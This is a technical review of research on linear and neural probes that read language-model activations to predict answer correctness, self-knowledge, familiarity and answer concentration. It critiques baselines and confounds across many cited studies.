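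The researchers also used the predictions to change what the models did. At each step, the model wrote ten candidate sentences, a probe (here a small neural network) scored them, and the program kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. Without this selection, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, sided with the forum writers in 70% of its responses. Choosing low-scoring sentences reduced this to 14%, and choosing high-scoring ones raised it to 94%. The 14% and 94% figures exclude responses that did not follow the required format (8% and 15% of responses, respectively). Since the method only selects among sentences the model wrote, the large shifts are good evidence that the probe's scores predict how a sentence will affect the outcome.

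### How early in the reasoning a prediction works

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations from early in the reasoning predict whether the final answer will be correct. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which passes each token's vector through the same layers several times. The probe received activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test included only the 412 responses that had not stated an answer by then, 45 of which were eventually wrong. The probe predicted which would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for simple features of the visible text.

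With only 45 errors, the estimated gain from the activations is uncertain, ranging from 0.13 to 0.37. The author fixed the detector and all thresholds before generating any data, which rules out choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. However, the activations were compared with weak features. In comparisons between different questions, some stronger predictors that use only the text did about as well as the activations.

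Predicting the course of a model's reasoning is much harder than predicting whether its answer is correct, which is a single yes-or-no property. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well activations along a chain of thought predict the next eight tokens. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the true token more than half the time, and accuracy then fell with distance. Ma and Rui found a similar decline in ordinary text.

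The length of a model's reasoning is easier to predict than its wording. Kortukov and colleagues cite *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), by Zhichen Dong and others, which found that activations on the prompt encode the response's length, its number of reasoning steps and the model's confidence. But in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, activations from the start of the reasoning did not precisely predict its length on tasks such as common-sense questions. The paper also includes a warning that features of the task can make such predictions look better than they are. If one kind of problem always takes longer, a probe can predict length by recognising the kind of problem. Both results could be true if activations contain a rough estimate of length that is too imprecise to count as a plan.

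A probe can combine the activations from all tokens so far instead of reading only one position. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) keeps the largest value each activation has reached so far, in the prompt or in the reasoning. Probes for several layers each make a prediction, and a final classifier combines them. Repeating this at every token produces a running forecast of the model's final output, so an operator can see when the forecast changes.

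Probes that use activations from the whole chain of thought can also estimate whether its conclusion is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests linear probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events. The probes used activations pooled over the model's reasoning to estimate the chance that a forecast was correct. Their estimates matched the actual success rate much more closely than the model's stated confidence did. They come too late to save the computation used for reasoning, but before anyone knows whether the forecast event will happen.

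## Whether the signal belongs to the model or to the question

A probe that predicts which questions a model will answer correctly is evidence that the model has information about its own abilities only if the probe passes two comparisons. It must predict success better than simple features of the question's text, such as length or subject, and better than a probe trained on the activations of another model that reads the same question. If it does, the model's activations contain a private signal, meaning information about the model's coming behaviour that an outside reader of the question lacks.

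The prompt and the weights together determine the activations, so a private signal can only come from the weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Two models that learned different facts may process the same question differently. An outside reader can also learn something about the weights from a record of which questions the model got right. In most of the comparisons below, the outside reader has such a record because the researchers train it on the same labels as the probe.

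The results on trivia, mathematics and code leave little doubt that probes can predict success, provided that the labels are sound.

### Labels that create a signal

A probe learns whatever its labels measure, which may not be correctness. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small open-weight models to read the premises of a logical argument and write its conclusion. A simple keyword rule labelled 15.7% of the conclusions correct, but two leading language models, judging by a strict standard, accepted only 5.5%. Whether an answer contains the right keywords depends partly on its length and wording, so activations that reflect those features will predict the keyword label. This false signal persisted when Villuri and colleagues tested the probes on new material, a check that would normally expose a shortcut.

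Incomplete answer lists cause a similar problem. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of Daniel Bernoulli, where a dataset lists only physics as his field. A model that answers "mathematics" is right, but its answer counts as an error. If such gaps are more common in some subjects than in others, a probe can predict these "errors" by recognising the subject.

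A limit on answer length can also distort the labels. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin tested a looped model on school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers from which a program could extract a result were correct. Many of the errors at 224 tokens were therefore solutions that the limit had cut short, and a probe trained on those labels would partly predict answer length.

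Even with accurate labels, a probe may predict correctness only by tracking the model's own judgement, because a model usually endorses its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found that when models confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one, probes trained on correctness often scored the wrong answer higher. Lu also estimated one direction for the model's judgement and another for correctness, using four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Only the judgement direction carried over between mathematics and factual recall. The model's judgement could still be a private signal, but it would fail to predict correctness when the model is confidently wrong.

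### Predicting success from the question alone

Some benchmarks make it easy to predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. Kazei describes benchmarks that combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training data ends. The model gets most of the first group right and most of the second wrong, so a probe can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Kazei's remedy is to add obscure questions about older events, which the model also gets wrong. Kazei also trains a simple classifier on each question's year, subject, length and keywords, and credits the activations only with the improvement over this classifier.

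Such a list of features will miss some cues. Seo and colleagues avoided needing a list by giving each question to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and training a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. sBERT is far too small to store many of the answers, and the classifier's only information about Llama came from the labels. The classifier's AUROC still ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

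The highest score was on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. Llama got nearly everything right in some ParaRel subjects and nearly everything wrong in others, so recognising the subject was enough to predict most outcomes. Seo and colleagues then split the data so that the test questions came from subjects absent from the training set. They did the same for Explain, a dataset of questions that require longer answers.

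| Test | AUROC from sBERT | AUROC from Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Explain, familiar subjects | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On familiar ParaRel subjects, the activations reach an AUROC of 0.89, but a tiny encoder reaches 0.83, which makes the higher score weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it would be alone. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the activations led by only 0.03. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a similar pattern with a much larger text embedding, which did slightly better than the activations on trivia and usually worse on new subjects.

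Seo and colleagues treat the difference as the model's own contribution, but it is only a rough measure. Information that both sBERT and the activations contain is credited entirely to the question, even if the model also uses it to judge its own knowledge. The subtraction also wrongly credits the model with cues that sBERT misses but a larger encoder might detect. This second error is serious for anyone who wants to show a private signal, and the remedy is to compare the model with another of similar size.

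Llama's answer probabilities also provided some evidence of a signal outside the activations that the probes used. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and measured the probability it assigned to its answer. On new ParaRel subjects, these probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.73, slightly above the probe's 0.70, and combining the two gave 0.76.

### When the answer is visible

After a model has answered, an outside reader can also use the answer to predict whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues measured ten features of the length, format and completeness of their models' written conclusions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, these features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under the strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one. Probes on the activations reached 0.818 and 0.837, respectively. Combining the activations with the visible features predicted correctness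 no better than the visible features alone.

These models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which visible features can detect. A stronger model's wrong answers may look as polished as its right ones, which would give those features less to detect. But even before the models had answered, a baseline of four features, including the number of premises, the depth of the argument and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe on new material.

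Villuri and colleagues then designed a task in which the answer reveals almost nothing. The model receives premises and a candidate conclusion, and must answer yes or no to whether the conclusion follows. Half the conclusions are valid, and the rest differ from a valid one by a single change of meaning. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, said yes in all 1,200 trials. A probe on its activations still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap with the premises and 0.642 for a general text encoder.

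Some of the probe's performance came from the plausibility of the conclusion, since the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises from the prompt. So they looked separately at invalid conclusions that keep the same words but swap the roles in a sentence. For these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so the model's activations carried information about the argument that simple text features miss.

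This is good evidence that activations can contain more than surface features, but not that the signal is private to the model. The probe predicted whether the conclusion was valid, which any competent reader can check, while the model's own behaviour never varied. A probe on the activations of Phi-3.5, a model from a different family, reached 0.990 on the same trials.

### Difficulty and the individual attempt

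Some problems are harder than others, and a probe that ranks them by difficulty will have a high AUROC even if it has no information about how a particular attempt is going. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows this with a simple formula. Suppose a model makes several attempts at each problem. AUROC compares successful attempts with failed ones, and each such pair comes either from the same problem or from two different problems. If λ is the share of pairs from the same problem, then

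AUROC = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

A predictor that uses only the problem gives the same score to every attempt at that problem, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. The usual design has one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and the reported AUROC, however high, measures only how well the probe ranks problems.

Bulut tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt succeeds, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The predictor for each attempt was the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. Although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt, the AUROC was 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range that researchers have reported for probes on activations during reasoning.

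Bulut then reconstructed one such probe using public data from a smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. A probe on the activations from the first four tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems. When Bulut compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with a useful mix of successes and failures, the AUROC was 0.496, which is close to chance. It stayed close to chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning.

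Three of the 22 problems were exceptions. When Bulut trained probes specifically to tell attempts apart, the probes for these three reached between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. On two of the three, failed attempts were four to six times shorter than successful ones, which suggests that the model sometimes answered without reasoning. Failures were rare on these problems.

Bulut's result shows that the reconstructed probe predicts which problems the model tends to solve, rather than which attempts at a problem will succeed. It doesn't show whether the probe has information specific to the model. Even an ideal probe on the prompt would score 0.5 when comparing attempts at the same problem, because it can only predict the model's success rate on that problem. No one can tell that rate from the question alone, and it may differ between models.

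### Two answers to the same question

Kirin's looped-model study offers evidence on both the difficulty of the question and the individual attempt. The first experiment, described earlier, compared the activations only with the model's confidence in its tokens, a baseline that did not account for question difficulty. Kirin therefore generated another 1,164 logic questions that each required a three- or four-step proof, and fixed the analysis in advance.

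On these questions, the activations had an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline of token confidence and six features of the question, including the number of proof steps and the prompt length, reached 0.681. Adding the activations to this baseline raised it to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The gain over token confidence alone had been 0.153, so most of the activations' apparent advantage disappeared once the baseline included features of the question.

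Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and the question features. The activations therefore contain some information about the individual attempt.

The activations seem to contain mainly information about how soon the model will answer. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the model stated the wrong answer earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. The visible text also contains this information. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly.

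This is expected, because for a fixed question the activations of two attempts can differ only if the model sampled different tokens, and an outside reader can see those tokens. Activations could still make the information easier to use, but here they did not. The result is also fragile. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% with a sister version of the looped model, and neither result was clearly different from chance.

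### Whether another model can predict success as well

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, make the most thorough case against a private signal. They fine-tuned whole language models, rather than small probes, on about 10,000 examples to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. A model predicting its own correctness can use all its own knowledge and internal computations. If these contain a private signal, it should predict its correctness better than another model can.

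The main comparison used Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU. One version of the predictor received only the question, and the other also received the answer. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model whose success is predicted | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
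| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen predicts Llama's success far better than Llama does when both are shown the answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it check the answer. Results from the question alone are therefore the better test of a signal private to the model. In those results, Qwen is slightly better than Llama at predicting either model's success.

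Xiao and colleagues emphasise accuracy, which was 77.6% when Llama predicted itself and 78.2% when Qwen predicted Llama. But Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always guessing "right" would do about as well, which makes AUROC more informative than accuracy here. Qwen's AUROC is 0.031 higher than Llama's when predicting Qwen, but only 0.006 higher when predicting Llama. This is consistent with models having a small advantage in predicting themselves, of about 0.01 on average. With just two models, a difference this small could easily be noise.

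Their wider tests support the same conclusion. Five smaller models were used, without training, to predict their own and each other's success, and Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five. For example, it predicted Mistral-7B's success with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models. This general predictor's AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors trained on a single model's record. It predicted Qwen3-8B better than a Qwen3-8B trained only to predict itself (0.867 against 0.835). On Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, it scored 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

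If success depended mostly on information private to each model, the records of other models should not help this much. But the general predictor had about eight times as many training examples as each specialised one. It was also given the answers in these tests, and much of what it learned may be how to check them. When the predictors were given only the question, the general one was still about two percentage points more accurate, which suggests that the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

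### Testing where models disagree

That overlap in difficulty could hide a private signal. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and each is the only one right on 10. A probe on the second model's activations that perfectly detects that model's success, and nothing else, would predict the first model's success with an AUROC of 0.79. An outside probe may therefore match a model's own probe by using the outside model's private signal.

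Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Masked by Consensus*. They predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B would correctly answer questions from five datasets. Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA (without its usual accompanying documents) test factual knowledge, while MATH and GSM1K contain mathematics problems. The models answered with greedy decoding, using at most 32 tokens for facts and 2,048 for mathematics.

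For each target model, Ashuach and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict the target's success from activations at the last token of the question, taken from every fifth layer. A self-probe used the target's own activations. A cross-model probe used activations from one of the other two models on the same question, and another probe used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text-embedding model of similar size. They then subtracted the AUROC of the best of these other probes from the self-probe's AUROC.

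On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. In mathematics, outside probes did equally well for all three models. On factual questions, cross-model probes matched the self-probes of Qwen and Llama. Gemma's self-probe did slightly better than the cross-model probes, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so Gemma may just represent questions in a more useful way.

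The target and the outside model were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The self-probe was ahead by about 5% in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

The 5% is a share of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score, so the difference in AUROC is smaller. The next table shows that difference for a later run that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as both a target and an outside source. Positive numbers mean the self-probe scored higher than the best cross-model probe, averaged over layers.

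| Target model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreement | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreement | MATH, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

All eight factual differences under disagreement are statistically significant. On Mintaka, the third factual dataset, only Llama's was significant in this run.

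The evidence for a private signal is consistent, but the signal is weak, and the probes did badly on these questions. For the significant results, AUROCs calculated from the published differences and percentages were roughly 0.46 to 0.56 for the best outside probes and 0.48 to 0.57 for the self-probes. At the best layers, the self-probes had a larger advantage, between 0.03 and 0.08 where significant, but their AUROC was still below 0.6.

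### Whether the disagreement test is fair

Restricting the test to disagreements removes questions that are easy for both models or hard for both. The probes must then predict which of the two models answers correctly. A question's general difficulty helps little with this, and neither probe has an obvious advantage.

An outside probe scores worse on these questions if it relies on the outside model's own success, because the target is right exactly when the outside model is wrong. In the example with 100 questions, the probe's AUROC would drop from 0.79 to 0. Some of the gap may therefore come from outside probes doing worse than chance, rather than from self-probes doing well. But this can happen only if the outside model's activations contain information specifically about that model's own success, which would itself be evidence of a private signal.

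Ashuach and colleagues trained every probe on the full range of questions and restricted only the test to the disagreements. If they had trained the probes only on the disagreements, the outside probe could have learned to reverse the outside model's success signal, and so predict the target's success correctly whenever it could predict the outside model's.

One objection is that the questions on which models disagree are unusual. They tend to lie near the edge of what the models know, where answers are less stable, and the activations they produce may differ from those on ordinary questions in ways that happen to favour self-probes. Ashuach and colleagues reply that such a shift should harm all probes equally, whereas outside probes lost more. But the objection is that a shift could affect the two kinds of probe differently. The mathematics results are a better answer. The researchers selected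 those questions in the same way and found no advantage for self-probes, so the selection alone does not seem to produce one.

Selecting only questions on which the two models disagree limits the result's practical value. An operator would have to run both models to find those questions, and over all questions the self-probe was rarely better. A more direct test would give one probe both models' activations and measure, over all questions, how much the target's activations improve the probe's predictions compared with using the other model's alone. Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing for this kind of comparison.

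### Why facts might differ from mathematics

The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, and then grew. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects each model's attempt to retrieve a fact from memory. Models trained on different data store different facts, and another model's activations cannot show whether the retrieval succeeded. They suggest that difficulty in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any capable model can detect.

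They also tested how much of a self-probe's performance comes from the names and nouns in a question. They gave the target model a sentence listing only those words and trained probes on the resulting activations to predict success on the original question. On the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. On GSM1K, where the nouns are things like savings accounts, they did no better than chance. For factual questions, then, much of the prediction depends on how the model processes particular names. Some of this can be predicted without access to the model, since anyone can tell that questions about a famous person are easier, and some may depend on what this model happened to learn.

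Answer length may also explain the contrast between facts and mathematics. The models answered factual questions in a few words but wrote long solutions to the mathematics problems. A model may have particular strengths in mathematics that appear only while it works through a problem, after the probe has read its activations at the end of the question. Testing factual questions that need long reasoning, or mathematics questions that need a one-line answer, would help separate the effect of subject from that of length.

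### Strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task

A model could also have a private signal about whole kinds of task. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) studied this in models that take both images and text, including some recent proprietary ones. It covered 11 kinds of task, including counting objects, reading text in images and solving visual mathematics problems. Difficulty was very strongly shared across models. The average accuracy of other models correctly predicted which of two kinds of task was harder for a given model in 94% of cases, weighted by the difference in accuracy.

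Kim and Moon predicted a model's accuracy on each kind of task from the other models' average accuracy, then took the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy to isolate what is particular to that model. They did the same for each signal and calculated the correlation between the two sets of differences. This correlation would be zero for a signal that follows only the difficulty shared across models. Linear probes on activations recorded before the model started solving a task revealed little about the model's particular weaknesses.

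A model's probabilities for its own answers were more informative. Kim and Moon let each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged these probabilities. Across 26 open-weight models the correlation was 0.26, and it was positive for 23 of them. With other models' probabilities on the same questions, the correlation was −0.01. Probabilities were available for only two of the proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra. Their correlations were 0.78 and 0.49 with all the questions of each kind, but 0.46 and 0.16 with five.

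Kim and Moon's null result before solving is consistent with Ashuach and colleagues' weak factual signal. Whether a model remembers a particular fact varies from question to question, and these differences may largely cancel out when averaged over a whole kind of task. The results from answer probabilities do show that model-specific information can appear after the question ends, where a probe on the prompt alone would miss it.

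## What the predictive signal may represent

A signal can be private to a model without indicating whether its answer is right. Ashuach and colleagues' examples of private information include successful retrieval from memory and confidence in reasoning, but a model can retrieve a falsehood or reason confidently to a wrong conclusion. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may therefore detect a property that usually accompanies right answers rather than correctness itself.

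There are four main candidates for what the probe detects. The first is truth, meaning whether the answer is correct. The second is familiarity, meaning how much the model has learned about the subject of the question. The third is concentration, meaning how strongly the model favours one answer over all the others it might give. The fourth is the answer the model is about to give, such as "Sydney" or option B, which helps predict correctness if some answers are right more often than others.

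Models are usually right about familiar subjects and usually consistent when they are right, so these properties occur together on most questions. Misconceptions and lucky guesses are exceptions. A model might consistently give the wrong answer, such as saying every time that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It might also guess correctly that an obscure footballer was born in Kraków, when it could as easily have named any of dozens of other cities.

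| What the probe reads | Confident misconception | Lucky guess |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Low | High |
| Familiarity | High | Low |
| Concentration | High | Low |
| Coming answer | "Sydney" | "Kraków", if the prompt already settles the guess |

Misconceptions are a better test of a truth signal than lucky guesses. If a model had information that its guess was right, it would not be guessing, so even a truth signal could classify lucky guesses correctly only by chance. Familiarity with the subject and concentration of probability on one answer behave alike in both cases, but they can differ in others. A model may be very familiar with Einstein and still spread its probability over many answers when asked for his shoe size.

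Kazei gives a general reason to doubt that probes detect truth. A model's activations must encode refusal at some point because refusing is the model's own decision, but the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, since that also depends on the world. In Kazei's tests, activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the question did, a difference within the noise.

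### Familiarity with the subject

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured familiarity and correctness on the same names. Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to identify athletes, cities, writers and musicians in one sentence each. The names were famous, real but obscure, or invented. Linear probes distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even in the smallest model.

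Yet the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five of its sampled answers. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Ignoring harmless omissions raised the counts for the four models to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Familiarity was therefore easy to detect from the activations even in models that could not yet describe the athletes reliably. Among the famous athletes, probes meant to distinguish right answers from wrong ones gave inconsistent results, and 42 names are too few to establish how well such probes work.

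In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka found that familiarity depends on what a model has learned, not only on how a name looks. After further training on Polish text, the correlation between the familiarity score and a subject's Wikipedia page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another.

Familiarity also affects behaviour. Brzezinka shifted the activations of Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction while it answered. Shifting them towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way lowered refusals on unknown names from 73% to zero. The second shift makes the model answer without giving it any new facts.

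### Recalling a falsehood

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether that knowledge is true. A model may draw on what it has learned about a subject and still give a wrong answer. For example, it may answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together.

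Earlier research described how models recall a fact. Early layers gather the subject's attributes at its tokens, attention in the middle layers carries them to the last token, and the upper layers select the attribute that answers the prompt. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer exceeded the average change for correct answers, they called the error associated, because it relied on the subject, and otherwise they called it unassociated.

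Llama 3 8B completed 12,293 factual prompts, giving 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Probes on the last token distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral 7B, the AUROCs were 0.92 and 0.63. The probability of Llama's answer distinguished correct answers from associated errors about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

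The two kinds of error are defined by attention from the subject, so part of the contrast follows from the definition. Cheang and colleagues therefore also corrupted the activations at the subject's tokens and at the last token. These changes affected correct answers and associated errors to a similar degree, and unassociated errors much less. This is better evidence that recalling a fact and recalling a falsehood use the same internal processes. But the overlap is not complete, since an AUROC of 0.69 is above chance.

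The mix of errors depends on which subjects a test covers. Among Llama's answers about the most popular subjects, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three errors in ten were associated, the kind that is hard for probes to detect. For the least popular subjects, about one error in a hundred was associated. A probe tested mostly on obscure subjects will therefore look better than it would on the subjects people ask about most.

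Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Llama refused 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. After the training on unassociated errors, it also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly.

These results are evidence against truth as the main signal, but they don't distinguish familiarity from concentration. Correct answers and associated errors both involved well-known subjects, and in both cases the model put most of its probability on a few answers.

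### Concentration of the possible answers

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose that probes for correctness mostly read the model's own preferences among answers. A model can reach the same answer through many different texts. Yu and colleagues call all the texts that lead to an answer its answer basin, and the total probability of those texts its basin mass, m(a). They measure concentration as the sum of the squared masses:

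C₂ = Σ m(a)²

C₂ is the probability that two independently sampled answers agree. If three answers have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, C₂ is 0.66, and if ten answers are equally likely, it is 0.1. C₂ is the same whether the answer with a probability of 0.8 is right or wrong. One can estimate C₂ by sampling several answers and calculating the fraction of pairs that agree. If three of four samples agree, three of the six pairs agree, so the estimate is 0.5.

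The hypothesis is that the activations at the end of the question reflect C₂, and those at the end of an answer reflect that answer's mass relative to the alternatives. At each position, a single direction should work for all questions.

To test the claim about the end of the question, Yu and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per GSM8K problem from four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, then trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt to predict C₂. Given two new problems, the probes correctly picked the one with more concentrated answers 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 63% to 74% for questions about social bias and safety. These results show that concentration can be predicted from the model's activations before it answers, but not that probes trained on correctness use it. The concentration probes might themselves rely on how hard a problem looks.

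In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues tested what correctness probes learn by training them on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, using activations from the end of each answer. In one version the model preferred the right answer in every pair, and in the other it preferred the wrong one. The labels marked the right answer in both versions, so a probe that detects truth should learn the same thing from each. The researchers compared the probes with a simple baseline that picks the answer whose wording is most probable. But in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes from the first version chose right answers more often than the baseline did, and probes from the second version chose them less often.

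Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers only, to score the one the model preferred higher. On the four-option questions of ARC, such a probe for Qwen2.5-7B chose the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. Models usually prefer right answers on this dataset, so a probe that tracks the model's preference will usually pick them.

One result fits the hypothesis less well. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote out full solutions to GSM8K problems, the probe trained on preferred right answers chose correctly on 78.7% of 188 problems. The probe trained on preferred wrong answers chose correctly on 70.7%, only 15 fewer problems. If that probe had simply learned to favour answers the model rarely gives, it should have done much worse.

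### Errors on which the model is consistent

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested whether probes still work when concentration hardly varies. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered calculation questions about company filings. For each answer, Wang sampled eight more and kept only the questions on which all eight agreed with the original. On FinQA, a set of questions written by financial analysts, between 15% and 23% of these consistent answers were wrong.

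On this selection, probes had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 when they used activations from the end of the question, and 0.70 to 0.77 when they used the whole answer. If they detected only concentration, they should have done little better than chance. The best single measure of the model's expressed confidence reached 0.55 to 0.62.

Concentration still varies somewhat among answers selected for matching in all eight samples, since even an answer with a 90% probability appears in all eight 43% of the time. But across all the FinQA answers, the probes' scores still correlated with correctness after Wang removed the linear contribution of every confidence measure. Concentration therefore seems to be only part of what these probes detect.

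The rest of the signal may reflect the kinds of calculation that a model reliably gets wrong, rather than truth. In a smaller pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625, which can only come from features of the text. A general truth signal should also have transferred better between datasets. Probes trained on FinQA lost between 0.07 and 0.16 in AUROC on another set of financial questions, and probes trained on that set also did worse on FinQA.

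### The coming answer and the true answer

In arithmetic, researchers can look separately for the model's answer and the true answer. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model, sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before it writes its answer. The probes predicted only the first digit, where most of the model's errors occur.

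Probes on the last few layers were about 92% accurate at predicting the digit the model was about to write. Other probes, trained to predict the correct digit, were right more than 90% of the time. The model's answers were wrong in half of the test cases, so a probe that copied the model's digit would have been right only about half the time.

The probe might have found the correct digit by adding the two numbers itself, since the prompt contains both and a small neural network could in principle learn to add. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers from layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy. If probes could add, they should have found the sum at layer 5 too, but they found it reliably only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later layers hold partial, noisy information about the sum, which the probe refines and the model does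 not fully use.

The check is helpful but not decisive. Reading six digits with six separate probes is easier than combining them in one probe, and later layers may rearrange the numbers into a form that is easier to add. A more convincing check would be to train the same kind of probe on the two numbers alone, without a language model, and see how well it learns to add from the same few hundred examples.

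Comparing the two predictions can detect errors, because the answer is probably wrong if the digit the model is predicted to output differs from the predicted correct digit. Most such detectors were over 90% accurate, against a base rate of 50%. Without retraining, they were still about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. But having the correct digit in its activations did not help the model much. When Sun and colleagues told it to redo 178 steps that a detector had correctly flagged as wrong, it corrected at most 21.

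How far this applies to factual questions is unclear. The two numbers in an addition prompt determine the sum, so the activations must contain what is needed to find it. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't contain the information needed to answer it, so a truth signal has to come from what the model learned in training, which may include the misconception that the capital is Sydney.

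### Truth and common misconceptions

The strongest evidence for a truth signal comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models (124 million to 14 billion parameters) these questions, each followed by a correct or an incorrect answer. Probes on the last token of the answer separated correct from incorrect answers on new questions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97. In the four models compared, asking the model whether the answer was true gave an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.64.

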